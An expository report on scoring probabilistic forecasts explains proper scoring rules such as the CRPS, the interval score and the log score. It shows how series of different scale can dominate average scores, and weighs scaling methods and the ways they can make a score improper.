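# Comparing probabilistic forecasts across series of different scale: average scores and pairwise win rates

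## What does a score for a probabilistic forecast measure?

A probabilistic forecast states how likely each possible value of an uncertain quantity is, whereas a point forecast gives a single number. Weather services, epidemiologists, energy companies and retailers use probabilistic forecasts and judge them with scoring rules. A scoring rule is a function that takes a forecast and the value that later occurred and returns a number, called a score. Analysts usually choose between two models by averaging their scores. This works well for one series, meaning one quantity observed repeatedly, such as weekly deaths in one state. It is awkward across many series of different sizes because most scores are in the units of the quantity being forecast. Some analysts therefore use the same few scoring rules to count how often one model beats the other, instead of averaging the scores.

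### Distributions, quantiles and intervals

A forecaster might describe tomorrow's afternoon temperature with a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 20°C and a standard deviation of 3.04°C. The cumulative distribution function of this forecast, F, gives the probability that the outcome will be x or lower for every temperature x. Quantiles invert this function, so the quantile at level τ is the temperature below which a share τ of the forecast's probability lies. Here the 5% quantile is 15°C, the median is 20°C and the 95% quantile is 25°C. The range from 15°C to 25°C is the central 90% prediction interval, with 5% of the probability on each side. Its miscoverage, α, is the probability outside the interval, which is 0.1 here.

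Many forecasts exist only as a list of quantiles. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of deaths and hospitalizations in the United States, asked each team for 23 quantiles, made up of the median and the endpoints of eleven central intervals (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021, *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*).

If a forecaster's 90% intervals are sound, about 90% of outcomes will fall inside them over many days. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022) calls forecasts "overconfident" when they are too narrow to reach their stated coverage. But a forecaster who gave the same wide interval every day could reach 90% coverage without telling anyone anything specific about tomorrow, so a useful score has to account for both the width of the forecast and its agreement with the outcomes.

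### Why honest reporting gives the best expected score

Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 0.7 and has to report some probability p. The Brier score, the standard score for yes-or-no events, is (p − y)², where y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. By the forecaster's own belief, the expected score is

0.7 (1 − p)² + 0.3 p² = 0.21 + (p − 0.7)²

and the last term vanishes only at p = 0.7. The honest report has an expected score of 0.21. Reporting 0.9 raises it to 0.25, and reporting certain rain raises it to 0.30. With lower scores better, any departure from the true belief costs something on average.

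A scoring rule with this feature is called proper. S(F, y) denotes the score of forecast F when the outcome is y. The rule is proper if, whenever outcomes follow a distribution G, no other forecast has a lower expected score than G. It is strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher expected score. Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper. If the rain example used the absolute gap |p − y| instead of the square, the expected score would be 0.7 − 0.4p, which is lowest at p = 1, so a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.7 would do best by forecasting rain with certainty.

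Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, use real data to show how badly an improper score can mislead. They took 16,015 forecasts of sea-level pressure over the Pacific Northwest, each built from five runs of a weather model, and turned each set of five into a normal distribution. The spread of the five runs was too small, since the typical error of their mean was 1.55 times the spread. They then looked for the factor by which to multiply the spread to get the best average score. Under four proper scores, the best factor was between 1.62 and 2.41, which correctly widens the forecasts. Under an improper score equal to the forecast density at the outcome, it was 0.05, which shrinks distributions that were already too narrow almost to single points.

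Under a proper score, an honest report has the best expected score, but it may not have the best score for a particular outcome. If it rains, the exaggerated report of 0.9 scores 0.01, which is better than the honest report's 0.09.

### The five scores

In the formulas below y is the outcome, and 1{...} equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise.

The **quantile score** judges a single quantile q at level τ:

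QS = 2(1 − τ)(q − y) if y < q, and QS = 2τ(y − q) if y ≥ q.

The quantile score penalizes outcomes above and below the forecast quantile q at different rates. At τ = 0.95, an outcome one degree above q adds 1.9 to the score, and an outcome one degree below adds 0.1. This asymmetry makes the score proper for that quantile. Raising q slightly increases the score by 2(1 − τ) per degree when the outcome lies below q and reduces it by 2τ per degree when the outcome lies above. The expected increase and decrease are equal exactly when the probability of an outcome below q is τ. At the median, the two rates are equal and the quantile score is the absolute error.

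The **interval score** judges a central prediction interval with lower end l, upper end u and miscoverage α:

IS = (u − l) + (2/α)(l − y) 1{y < l} + (2/α)(y − u) 1{y > u}.

The interval score is the width of the interval plus, if the outcome falls outside, a penalty proportional to its distance from the nearest endpoint. For a 90% interval, the penalty is 2/0.1 = 20 per degree.

If the temperature interval is 15°C to 25°C and the afternoon reaches 22°C, the outcome is inside the interval and the score is the width, 10. Any other temperature within the interval would give the same score. If the afternoon reaches 28°C, the outcome is 3 degrees above the interval and the score is 10 + 20 × 3 = 70.

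The interval score equals the sum of the quantile scores of the interval's two ends, divided by α, so the quantile scores give the same figures. At 22°C the score is 2 × 0.05 × 7 = 0.7 for the lower quantile and 2 × 0.05 × 3 = 0.3 for the upper one. These add up to 1, and dividing by α = 0.1 gives 10. At 28°C the score is 2 × 0.05 × 13 = 1.3 for the lower quantile and 2 × 0.95 × 3 = 5.7 for the upper one. These add up to 7, and dividing by 0.1 gives 70.

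An experiment by Gneiting and Raftery shows that the interval score can favor better intervals when coverage and average width do not. They simulated a process whose uncertainty changes from one step to the next and compared three ways of building 95% intervals, with 100,000 forecasts each. All three covered very nearly 95% of outcomes. The method with the narrowest intervals had an average width of 3.79, against 4.00 for intervals taken from the true distribution at each step. But the intervals from the true distribution had the better average interval score, 9.55 against 10.64. The other method had a lower average width because its intervals shrank when uncertainty was greatest, in the extreme to a single point.

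The **weighted interval score**, or WIS, combines the median m with K central intervals:

WIS = [ ½ |y − m| + Σₖ (αₖ/2) ISₖ ] / (K + ½).

With these weights, the WIS is the plain average of the quantile scores of the median and all the interval ends. For the temperature forecast, which has a median and one interval, the WIS is (0.7 + 2 + 0.3)/3 = 1 at 22°C and (1.3 + 8 + 5.7)/3 = 5 at 28°C.

The **continuous ranked probability score**, or CRPS, uses the whole distribution:

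CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx.

The function 1{y ≤ x} jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome y. It is the distribution function of a perfect forecast, which puts all its probability on y. The CRPS is the squared difference between F and this function, integrated over x. It also equals E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|, where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance from a draw to the outcome, and the second is half the average distance between two draws. If the forecast is a single point, the second term is zero and the CRPS is the absolute error.

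The CRPS is also the integral of the quantile score over all levels τ from 0 to 1. To check the factor of 2 in the quantile score, consider a point forecast, where every quantile equals the same value m. For an outcome y above m, the integral of 2τ(y − m) over τ is y − m. This is the absolute error, which is the correct CRPS for a point forecast. Because the CRPS is an integral of quantile scores, the WIS approaches it as evenly spaced quantiles are added. The approximation is already good at the Hub's 23 levels. Bracher and colleagues found almost perfect agreement between the two scores across 26 influenza models from the 2016/17 season.

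Constants differ between papers, so a reader who mixes formulas can easily be wrong by a factor of two. *Proper scoring rules for multivariate probabilistic forecasts based on aggregation and transformation* (Pic, Dombry and colleagues, 2025) leaves the 2 out of the quantile score, so it correctly writes the CRPS as twice the integral. *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series* (Corani, Damato and colleagues, 2026) includes the 2 in the quantile score and then counts it again, both in front of the integral and in the link to the interval score. With its formula for that link, the interval above would score 20 and 140. The error doubles every model's score, so it does not change any ranking.

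The **log score** is minus the logarithm of the density f that the forecast gave to the outcome, or of the probability if outcomes come in discrete categories:

LogS = −log f(y).

The log score does not depend on how the forecast spread its probability among the outcomes that did not occur. If a forecast gave the actual outcome zero probability, its log score is infinite, so one influenza forecasting challenge capped the score at 10. Bracher and colleagues point out that the capped score is no longer proper.

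The log score depends only on the probability a forecast gave to the outcome, while the other scores depend on distance from the outcome, so they can rank two forecasts differently. Bracher and colleagues give an example with two forecasts of a count, the first with mean 60 and standard deviation 31, the second with mean 80 and standard deviation 26.8. The outcome is 190, far above both means. The log score is better (lower) for the first forecast, 9.37 against 9.69, because its tail was slightly heavier near 190. The WIS is better for the second, 87.8 against 103.9, because its quantiles were generally closer to 190. If the count were hospital beds needed, the second forecast would have led to better preparation.

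### Units and signs

The quantile score, interval score, WIS and CRPS all have the same units as the outcome. In the 2025 memorandum *A Hydrologist's Guide to the CRPS* from ECMWF, the European weather centre, the daily scores for a simulated river forecast were between 15 and 45 cubic metres per second. Changing the units multiplies these four scores by the same factor as the outcome. It shifts the log score by a constant, because a density is a probability per unit of the outcome and is divided by that factor everywhere.

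The temperature forecast shows both effects. A Celsius degree is 1.8 Fahrenheit degrees, and the natural logarithm of 1.8 is 0.59.

| Score | Outcome 22°C | Outcome 28°C | Same outcomes, scored in °F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile score, 95% level | 0.3 | 5.7 | 0.54 and 10.26 |
| Interval score, 90% interval | 10 | 70 | 18 and 126 |
| WIS, median and 90% interval | 1.0 | 5.0 | 1.8 and 9.0 |
| CRPS | 1.22 | 6.29 | 2.19 and 11.33 |
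| Log score | 2.25 | 5.49 | 2.83 and 6.08 |

Comparing two forecasts of the same outcome cancels the constant, so the gap between their log scores is the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the gap between their CRPS values is 1.8 times as large in Fahrenheit.

Lower is better for every score in this report, but the literature has no single convention. Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, put a minus sign in front of the CRPS and none in front of the logarithm, so higher is better. Gneiting and Raftery do the same. Most newer work treats scores as penalties, so comparing their results with it requires flipping the signs first.

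### What forecast skill means

A score alone is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because it also depends on how predictable the outcome is. If outcomes are normal with standard deviation σ and the forecast is that same distribution, the expected CRPS is σ/√π, or about 0.56σ. Suppose afternoon temperatures over a season have a standard deviation of 5°C, while the true distribution for each day has a standard deviation of 3.04°C. A forecaster who issues each day's true distribution has an expected CRPS of about 1.7°C, compared with 2.8°C for one who issues the seasonal distribution every day. In a town where the seasonal standard deviation is 2°C, a forecaster who issues the seasonal distribution every day has an expected CRPS of about 1.1°C, which is the lowest, and therefore best, of the three scores even though this forecaster knows nothing about the day's weather.

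A forecast has skill if its expected score is lower than that of a stated reference on a stated set of targets. In meteorology the reference is usually climatology, the historical distribution for the place and time of year. Gneiting and Raftery stress that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations; otherwise differences in difficulty get mixed up with differences in ability.

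Nobody can observe an expected score, so analysts compare average scores over the outcomes they have. They also need to state which scoring rule they used. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that the true distribution scores best in the long run under any proper rule. Real comparisons are nearly always between imperfect forecasts, however, and Waghmare and Ziegel note that two proper rules can rank these in opposite orders, even with unlimited data.

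## Why do series with large values dominate an average score?

CRPS is measured in the units of the series being forecast. Scores run into the hundreds for a series whose outcomes vary by thousands, but are mostly below one or two for a series whose outcomes vary by one or two. The larger scores therefore dominate the average, and the model with the best average is often the one that did best on the few most uncertain series, even if it did badly on the rest.

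### How scores grow with scale

Suppose an analyst multiplies a forecast and its outcome by a positive number c, for instance by 1,000 when rewriting a series from thousands into single units. The ends of a prediction interval become cl and cu, so its width becomes c(u − l). An outcome that missed the interval by y − u now misses it by c(y − u), and the penalty rate 2/α stays the same because α is a probability. The interval score is therefore c times what it was. The WIS is a weighted average of interval scores and the median's absolute error, which all grow by the factor c, so the WIS does too. For the CRPS, the result follows from writing the score as a difference of average distances:

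E|cX − cy| − ½ E|cX − cX′| = c ( E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′| ).

A score is homogeneous of degree b if multiplying the forecast and outcome by c multiplies the score by cᵇ. The interval score, the WIS and the CRPS have degree 1, and squared error has degree 2. Homogeneity is useful when all the data change units together. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that converting wind speeds from kilometres per hour to knots doesn't change the assessment of the forecasts, because every score changes by the same factor. When series differ in scale, the factor differs between them, so the average gives more weight to series with larger factors.

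Even perfect forecasts have larger scores on more uncertain series. A correct normal forecast with standard deviation σ has an expected CRPS of σ/√π, or about 0.564σ. A correct 90% interval extends 1.645σ to either side of the mean, so its width is 3.29σ. The average overshoot beyond the upper end is 0.0209σ, counting zero when there is none, and the lower end is symmetric. The interval score adds a penalty of 20 per unit of overshoot, which comes to 0.84σ for the two sides together, so the expected interval score is about 4.13σ.

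These formulas depend on the spread of the outcomes, not their level. A series with values near one million has small scores if forecasters can predict it to within a few units. In practice, uncertainty usually rises with level. In *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) measured how quickly the WIS rises with the forecast median, using forecasts from the European counterpart of the American Forecast Hub for COVID-19 cases and deaths in 32 locations. The WIS grew in proportion to the median raised to a power between 0.83 and 0.89, depending on the target and the number of weeks ahead. For cases two weeks ahead, the power was 0.877, so a median ten times as large goes with a WIS about 7.5 times as large, and a median of 100,000 goes with a WIS about 3,200 times that for a median of 10.

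Forecasts of equal quality can therefore have very different average scores. *Scaling-aware rating of count forecasts* (Tichy, Babounikau and colleagues, 2022) shows this with daily sales from the M5 retail forecasting competition. The researchers fitted a forecast to the sales themselves so that, at each predicted rate, actual sales followed the Poisson distribution with that rate. They work for Blue Yonder, which sells forecasting software, and think no retailer can do much better without information on individual shoppers. The average score, a version of the CRPS for whole numbers, was 0.633 for one food department and 0.182 for one hobby department. The food score was higher because food sold faster, but a manager might conclude that the food forecasts needed work.

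Tichy and colleagues call comparing two models on one fixed dataset the "least problematic" use of scale-dependent scores, because scale affects both models in similar ways. A model that is better on every series also has the better average, whatever the scales of the series. But when each model is better on some of the series, those scales can determine which model has the better average.

### Ten series and two models

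Suppose nine series have standard deviation 1 and a tenth has standard deviation 1,000. All outcomes are normally distributed, and two models forecast the correct mean for every series. Model A gives the correct distribution for the nine small series, but its distribution for the large one is 10% too wide. Model B gives the correct distribution for the large series, but its distributions for the small ones are twice as wide as they should be.

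For a normal forecast with the right mean and k times the true standard deviation, a formula from Bolin and Wallin reduces to

expected CRPS = σ ( √(2 + 2k²) − k ) / √π.

With k = 1, this equals 0.564σ, the score of a perfect forecast. It is 0.24% higher with k = 1.1 and 16% higher with k = 2.

| Expected CRPS | Each small series | Large series | Average of all ten | Average with the large series in thousands |
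|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.564 | 565.53 | 57.06 | 0.564 |
| Model B | 0.656 | 564.19 | 57.01 | 0.647 |

Model B has the better average score, although it is 16% worse on nine series and model A is only 0.24% worse on one. That one series is large, so model A's error on it adds 1.34 points, while model B's errors on the other nine add 0.09 points each, or 0.82 in total. Model B also has the better expected average on the 90% interval score, at 418.5 against 421.4 for model A.

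If the analyst records the large series in thousands, its standard deviation becomes 1 and model A wins clearly, although the forecasts differ only in their units. The ranking switches when the standard deviation of the large series is about 614, so recording it in dozens would also make A the winner.

These are expected scores, and a real comparison is noisier. For one outcome of the large series, model A's CRPS can be 23 points better or worse than model B's, depending on whether the outcome falls far from the mean or close to it. The nine small series together can shift the total by only a few points. In a single round of ten forecasts, the outcome of the large series therefore almost always determines which model has the better average.

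### Local scale invariance

Bolin and Wallin begin with two normal variables, both with mean zero, one with standard deviation 0.1 and the other with standard deviation 1. They vary the forecast's standard deviation for each variable and compute the expected average score. They then do the same for errors in the mean, in proportion to each variable's standard deviation. In both cases the average CRPS is much more sensitive to errors in the second variable. By their formulas, doubling the forecast's standard deviation raises the expected CRPS by 0.009 for the first variable and by 0.092 for the second, while the log score rises by 0.318 for either one. A model that forecasts the second variable better will therefore probably win under the CRPS, even if it is much worse on the first.

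A property called local scale invariance describes this difference between scores. Its definition starts from a true distribution with center μ and spread σ, and a forecast whose center, spread, or both are off by a small fraction of σ. The number t is that fraction, so a forecast with t = 0.1 might have a spread of 1.1σ.

The next step is to find how much this error costs, meaning how far the forecast's expected score exceeds that of the true distribution. Under a proper score the cost is never negative, and at t = 0 it is zero. A smooth curve that touches zero and never goes below it must be flat at that point, so the cost has no term proportional to t. For small errors it is approximately

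cost ≈ s × t²,

where s, the scale function, may depend on σ and on whether the error is in the center or the spread. A score is locally scale invariant if s is the same for every σ. An error of 10% of the spread then costs the same on a calm series as on a volatile one.

For normal distributions with an error in the spread, expanding the formulas gives s = σ/(4√π), or about 0.14σ, for the CRPS and s = 1 for the log score. With an error in the center, s is about 0.28σ for the CRPS and ½ for the log score.

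The scale function of the CRPS grows with σ because the CRPS is homogeneous, meaning that multiplying the forecast and the outcome by a positive constant multiplies the score by the same constant. If the forecasts for a series with σ = 1 and a series with σ = 1,000 are both 10% too wide, the second case is the first multiplied by 1,000, so the scores and the penalty for the error are 1,000 times larger. Under the log score, enlarging a series adds the same constant to the expected scores of the too-wide forecast and the correct one, so the penalty does not change. In the ten-series example, the log score penalty is 0.009 for model A's single error and 2.86 in total for model B's nine errors. Model A wins by the same margin whether the analyst records the large series in units or in thousands.

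Bolin and Wallin show that absolute error depends on scale in the same way as the CRPS, and that the scale function of squared error grows with σ². They also construct a scaled CRPS that is locally scale invariant. *Fast and robust cross-validation-based scoring rule inference for spatial statistics* (2024) derives the scale function of a newer score and shows that this score depends less on scale than the CRPS but is still not invariant.

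The definition of s differs between papers. In *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts*, Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2023) write the penalty as σ² × s × t², so an invariant score has s proportional to 1/σ². In this notation, s for the CRPS should be proportional to 1/σ, but they give it as proportional to σ, which is correct only in Bolin and Wallin's notation.

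Bolin and Wallin require only that the penalty for small errors not depend on scale, because a completely scale-invariant score would ignore sharpness, the narrowness of the forecast. If the expected score stayed the same whenever forecast and outcome were both stretched by the same factor, every perfect normal forecast would have the same expected score, however wide it was. Such a score would rate the daily and seasonal temperature forecasters from the previous section equally, since outcomes over the season agree with both forecasters' stated distributions, even though the daily forecaster knows more and so gives narrower forecasts. The log score meets the weaker condition and still gives the daily forecaster a better expected score, 2.53 against 3.03.

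### Uneven uncertainty within one series

The same problem can arise in a single series if some periods are harder to predict than others. Bolin and Wallin simulated a series of this kind, similar to the returns on a stock that has calm and turbulent spells:

Xₜ = 0.95 Xₜ₋₁ + noise with standard deviation 0.5,

yₜ = exp(Xₜ) × noise with standard deviation 1.

The outcome yₜ has mean zero and standard deviation exp(Xₜ), where Xₜ drifts slowly up and down with a long-run standard deviation of 1.6. The spread of the outcomes is therefore about 25 times as large when Xₜ is one standard deviation above its mean as when it is one below.

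The simulation used 500 series of 600 observations each. To keep the analysis simple, the forecaster could see Xₜ, so a model could be wrong only about the standard deviation of the second noise term. The correct model set it to 1, and two rivals set it to 1 + Δ and 1 − Δ, with Δ up to 0.5. The log score and the scaled CRPS gave the correct model the best average score almost equally often, and the CRPS did so considerably less often.

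The CRPS did worse here because its average was noisy. Every score in the comparison is proper, so with a long enough series each would rank the correct model first almost every time. But the average CRPS depends mainly on the turbulent spells. An average with weights w is about as informative as an equally weighted average of (Σw)²/Σw² observations. With weights proportional to exp(Xₜ), this is about 8% of the observations in a long series.

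The same problem arises with spatial models, which analysts often test by leaving out one measuring location at a time and predicting it from the others. An isolated location is harder to predict than one with close neighbors, so it counts for more in the average CRPS. In Bolin and Wallin's simulations with 100 and 200 locations, the CRPS again picked the true model less often than the log score did. They also fitted a model to daily pedestrian counts on 227 street segments in Stockholm. Excluding around 20 segments with the highest expected counts halved the average CRPS.

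### Sensitivity to outliers

A few observations can also dominate an average score because their outcomes were very surprising. This problem is separate from scale dependence, and a locally scale invariant score can still have it. Bolin and Wallin illustrate it with two models that each forecast two variables.

For the first variable, both models forecast a mean of 0, with standard deviations of 0.01 for model 1 and 0.1 for model 2. The outcome is 0, so model 1's forecast is much better. For the second variable, model 1 forecasts a mean of 5 with a standard deviation of 0.8, and model 2 forecasts a mean of 4.9 with a standard deviation of 0.85. The outcome is 0.5, more than five standard deviations below either mean, so both forecasts are about equally bad.

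| | CRPS, first variable | CRPS, second variable | Log score, first variable | Log score, second variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.002 | 4.05 | −3.69 | 16.5 |
| Model 2 | 0.02 | 3.92 | −1.38 | 14.15 |

Model 2 has a slightly better average under both the CRPS and the log score. The first variable barely affects the average CRPS. Under the log score, model 1 gains 2.3 points on that variable because its forecast is ten times narrower. But it loses slightly more than that on the second variable, where both models gave the outcome almost no probability and model 1's forecast was a little further from it. Model 1 does better under the scaled CRPS.

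With a normal forecast, the log score grows with the square of the distance between the outcome and the mean, while the CRPS grows only in proportion to the distance. Bolin and Wallin call a score robust if it stays below some limit however extreme the outcome is, and neither score meets this definition. But the ten-series example contains no outliers. Its ranking comes from expected scores, so removing surprising outcomes would not fix it.

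Switching from the CRPS to the log score to avoid scale dependence makes an evaluation more sensitive to outliers, which can favor models with wide distributions. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (2025) reports such a pattern in the published forecasts of the 50 best teams in the M5 competition, where forecasters with higher variance ranked clearly better under the log score and clearly worse under the CRPS. The teams had submitted only quantiles, so the log scores also depend on how the analysis filled in a density between and beyond them.

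### When large series should count for more

In many applications the extra weight on large series is correct. Bracher and colleagues defend it for epidemics by comparing a forecast of 200 deaths when 400 occur with a forecast of 2 deaths when 4 occur. A percentage error treats the two alike because both are 50% too low, but the first misses 200 deaths and the second misses 2. A health agency that wants to limit the total error in deaths should penalize the first a hundred times as much. The absolute error, the CRPS and the WIS all do this if the forecasts are single points.

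If a retail planner orders the median of a sales forecast, the absolute error is the number of units left over or missing. Other quantiles apply when a missing unit and a spare one have different costs. For example, the quantile score at level 0.95 suits a shop for which a missing unit costs 19 times as much as a spare one. Adding the scores of different products then gives a total cost, if a missing unit costs the same for every product.

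That condition often fails, and the usual scores were not designed around it. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (2023) points out that the WIS weights its quantiles equally to approximate the CRPS, not to suit any particular public health decision. Averaging over decisions with different losses from preparing too much and too little can also yield the WIS. But an agency still has to ask whether its own losses resemble that average, and whether a missing hospital bed does equal harm in a large city and in a remote county.

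The M5 competition handled importance separately from scale. *Scalable Probabilistic Forecasting in Retail with Gradient Boosted Trees* (2023) describes its measure, which first divides each series' quantile scores by the past error of a naive forecast to remove the effect of the series' size. The measure then averages the scaled scores, with weights based on each series' recent sales in dollars. A product with a few expensive sales can therefore count for more than one with many cheap sales. A plain average of CRPS values would instead have weighted products by how many units they sold and how erratic their sales were. However, Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021), in *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*, found the M5 measure less reliable than other measures for ranking forecasts, mainly because of its scaling and its use of series that were totals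 of other series.

Bolin and Wallin argue for local scale invariance but also give an example that counts against it. In the example, each county's number of disease cases follows a Poisson distribution whose mean is the county's population times a common rate. They write that a locally scale invariant score would remove the weighting by population, so an individual in a small county would count for more than one in a large county.

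Their conclusion holds for errors of the same size relative to each county's spread, but not for equal percentage errors. If one county has 1,000 expected cases and another has 10, a forecast that is 10% too high in both is off by about three standard deviations in the large county and a third of one in the small county. Even under the log score, which is locally scale invariant, the penalty is 100 times as large in the large county, exactly in proportion to population.

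Other losses are relative. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues give the example of extreme rainfall in a region where some places have much heavier storms than others. Builders have adapted drains and bridges to local conditions, so a forecast error of a given size relative to the usual local storm does comparable harm everywhere.

The purpose of the comparison also matters. If all ten series in the earlier example count deaths, and an agency wants the smallest total CRPS, model B is the right choice and rewriting the large series in thousands would be a mistake. For a researcher who wants to know which model generally judges uncertainty better, nine series favor A by a wide margin and one favors B by a narrow margin. Bosse and colleagues argue that epidemic forecasts for different places and periods may provide similar amounts of information about a forecaster's ability, and that an average that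 depends mostly on the largest numbers loses much of that information.

Bosse and colleagues scored forecasts in the European data on both the original numbers and their logarithms, which turn absolute errors into approximately relative ones. For a single target, the ranking of the models stayed mostly the same on both scales. The models' relative performance changed considerably when scores were averaged over many targets, where the weight on large numbers matters. Scoring the original numbers heavily penalized forecasts that predicted further growth after a wave had peaked, but only lightly penalized those that missed a new wave while cases were still low. An agency that counts every death equally may still want to give more weight to missed waves, because early warning leaves it more time to act.

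## Can scores be put on a common scale before they are averaged?

To make dissimilar series count about equally, an analyst can change the scores before averaging them. The usual method is to divide each series' scores by a number that reflects the size or uncertainty of that series. Another is to score the logarithms of the forecasts and outcomes. Some scoring rules are locally scale invariant and need no adjustment. Each method fails on certain kinds of data, and dividing by the wrong number makes a proper score improper.

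### Dividing by a scaling factor

The mean scaled score of a model over n series is

(1/n) Σᵢ Sᵢ / cᵢ,

where Sᵢ is the model's average score on series i and cᵢ is the scaling factor of that series. In the ten-series example from the previous section, dividing each CRPS by the standard deviation of its series gives an average of about 0.564 for model A and 0.647 for model B. Model A now wins whether the analyst records the large series in units or in thousands, because the score and the factor change together.

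The true standard deviation is unknown in practice, so analysts estimate a factor from past data. A common choice is the past error of a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier, such as last January's sales for this January. With T past observations and a season of m steps, the factor is

c = (1/(T − m)) Σ |yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ|, summed over t from m + 1 to T.

Dividing the absolute error of a point forecast by this factor gives the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE. Probabilistic scores can be scaled the same way. Bracher and colleagues note that the M4 forecasting competition used a scaled interval score and that the M5 measure is a scaled version of the WIS. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, divides quantile scores at nine levels by the seasonal naive forecast's error on past data.

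This factor works well on stable series. If outcomes are independent draws from one normal distribution with standard deviation σ and the season is one step long, the average distance between consecutive values is 2σ/√π. That is twice the expected CRPS of a perfect forecast, whose scaled score is therefore about 0.5 whatever σ is. In the ten-series example, the averages would be 0.500 for model A and 0.573 for model B.

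Each score can also be divided by the past mean of its series. This suits sales or case counts whose uncertainty rises in proportion to their level. But the mean measures level, not uncertainty, so a series near one million that forecasters can predict to within a few units would have almost no weight in the average. The mean also depends on where the measurement scale places zero. A perfect forecast for the town whose afternoon temperatures average 20°C, with a standard deviation of 3.04°C, has an expected CRPS of 1.7°C. Dividing by the mean gives 0.086 in Celsius, 0.045 in Fahrenheit and 0.006 in kelvins.

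An analyst can also divide each series' score by a reference model's past score on that series, such as the average CRPS of a seasonal forecast over earlier years. This divisor is in the same units as the score and reflects how hard the series is to predict. Each series' weight in the average depends on the choice of reference. If the reference predicts one series unusually well, that series has a small divisor and counts for more.

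Any of these factors can be close to zero. Suppose a spare part sold only one unit in the past 100 weeks. The week-to-week differences are zero except for one rise and one fall, so the past naive error is 2/99, or about 0.02. If the forecast for the next week is zero and three units sell, the scaled error is about 150. On an ordinary series it would be around 1, so this one week can decide the comparison. If the part had never sold, the factor would be zero and the scaled score undefined. Shchur and colleagues checked that the problem does not occur in their tasks.

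A scaling factor computed from past data can also fail when the spread of a series changes. Suppose the large series in the ten-series example had a standard deviation of 1 until just before the forecasts began. All ten factors would then be the same, so the mean scaled score would rank the models as the plain average does, and model B would win again. Model A is much better on the other nine series, so the spread of the large series would have to grow more than 614-fold to reverse the ranking. When two models are close, a much smaller change is enough to reverse it.

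Corani and colleagues note that no single scaling factor suits every kind of change and irregularity in a large dataset, although the choice of factor mattered little in their own experiments. The earlier analysis of the M5 competition by Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues, however, traced part of that measure's unreliability to its scaling.

Even a good scaling factor leaves two problems. Each series has only one factor, so if a series has calm and turbulent spells, the turbulent ones still dominate its average. A few very bad forecasts can also dominate the average over all series. *Context is Key* (Williams, Ashok and colleagues, 2024) reports an example of this second problem from a benchmark of 71 tasks that combine past data with written information about the future. The benchmark's score is a version of the CRPS, scaled by the typical range of each task's outcomes and capped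 at 5 for forecasts that missed by at least five times the range of the outcomes. GPT-4o had the best average rank in the main results, 4.4, but its average score of 0.274 was worse than the 0.262 of Mixtral-8x7B, whose average rank was 8.5. The paper attributes the gap to a small number of severe failures by GPT-4o.

### Which factors keep a score proper

Suppose an outcome follows a distribution G, with probability g(y) for each value y. If the factor c is the same for every possible outcome, the expected scaled score of a forecast F is

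Σ g(y) S(F, y) / c = (1/c) × Σ g(y) S(F, y).

Dividing by c changes the size of every forecast's expected score but not which forecast has the lowest, so the score stays proper if c is known before the outcome and does not depend on the forecast. The factor may differ between series and between dates. For example, an analyst could divide each day's score for a volatile stock by the stock's average movement over the previous month. The choice of factors can still change how two imperfect models rank.

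If the factor depends on the outcome, the expected scaled score is

Σ [g(y)/c(y)] S(F, y).

The terms g(y)/c(y) form a probability distribution when rescaled to add up to one. A proper score has its best expected value when the forecast matches the probabilities used to weight it, so the best report is this distribution rather than G. It exaggerates the probability of outcomes with small c(y). Ólafsdóttir and colleagues state the general rule that multiplying a proper score by a function of the outcome makes it improper unless the function is constant.

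Suppose the outcome is 1 or 10 with equal chance, and an analyst divides the CRPS by the outcome. If a forecaster reports probability p for 1, the CRPS is 9(1 − p)² when the outcome is 1 and 9p² when it is 10. The expected scaled score is

½ × 9(1 − p)² / 1 + ½ × 9p² / 10.

The expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when a forecaster gives the smaller value a probability of p = 10/11, or about 0.91. That forecast has an expected score of 0.41. A forecaster who knows and reports the true probability of 0.5 has an expected score of 1.24, which is about three times as bad.

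The bias is also large for smoother distributions. If the logarithm of the outcome is normal with standard deviation 0.5 and the score is divided by the outcome, the forecast with the best expected score has quantiles that are all 22% too low. In general, dividing scores by positive outcomes favors models that forecast low.

Averaging the divisor over several outcomes reduces the distortion if those outcomes are independent. With ten independent steps, each equally likely to be 1 or 10, dividing by the mean of all ten outcomes makes the best report 0.55 instead of 0.91. But if the level of the whole window is uncertain, so that the outcomes are either all 1 or all 10, the best report is still 0.91, however long the window is.

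### Published metrics that divide by realised values

*Context is Key* describes dividing the CRPS by the mean absolute value of the outcomes as a common approach, but objects that the resulting score is not proper and is much larger for series close to zero. *Overcoming the Modality Gap in Context-Aided Forecasting* (2026) still uses a version of this approach. It divides the average CRPS of each forecast window by the mean absolute outcome in that window, plus a millionth to avoid dividing by zero, and caps the result at 5. Because the divisor depends on the outcomes, an average of these scores over many windows can favor forecasts that are too low. The cap also makes the score improper, because a forecast that has reached it can be even further off without raising its score.

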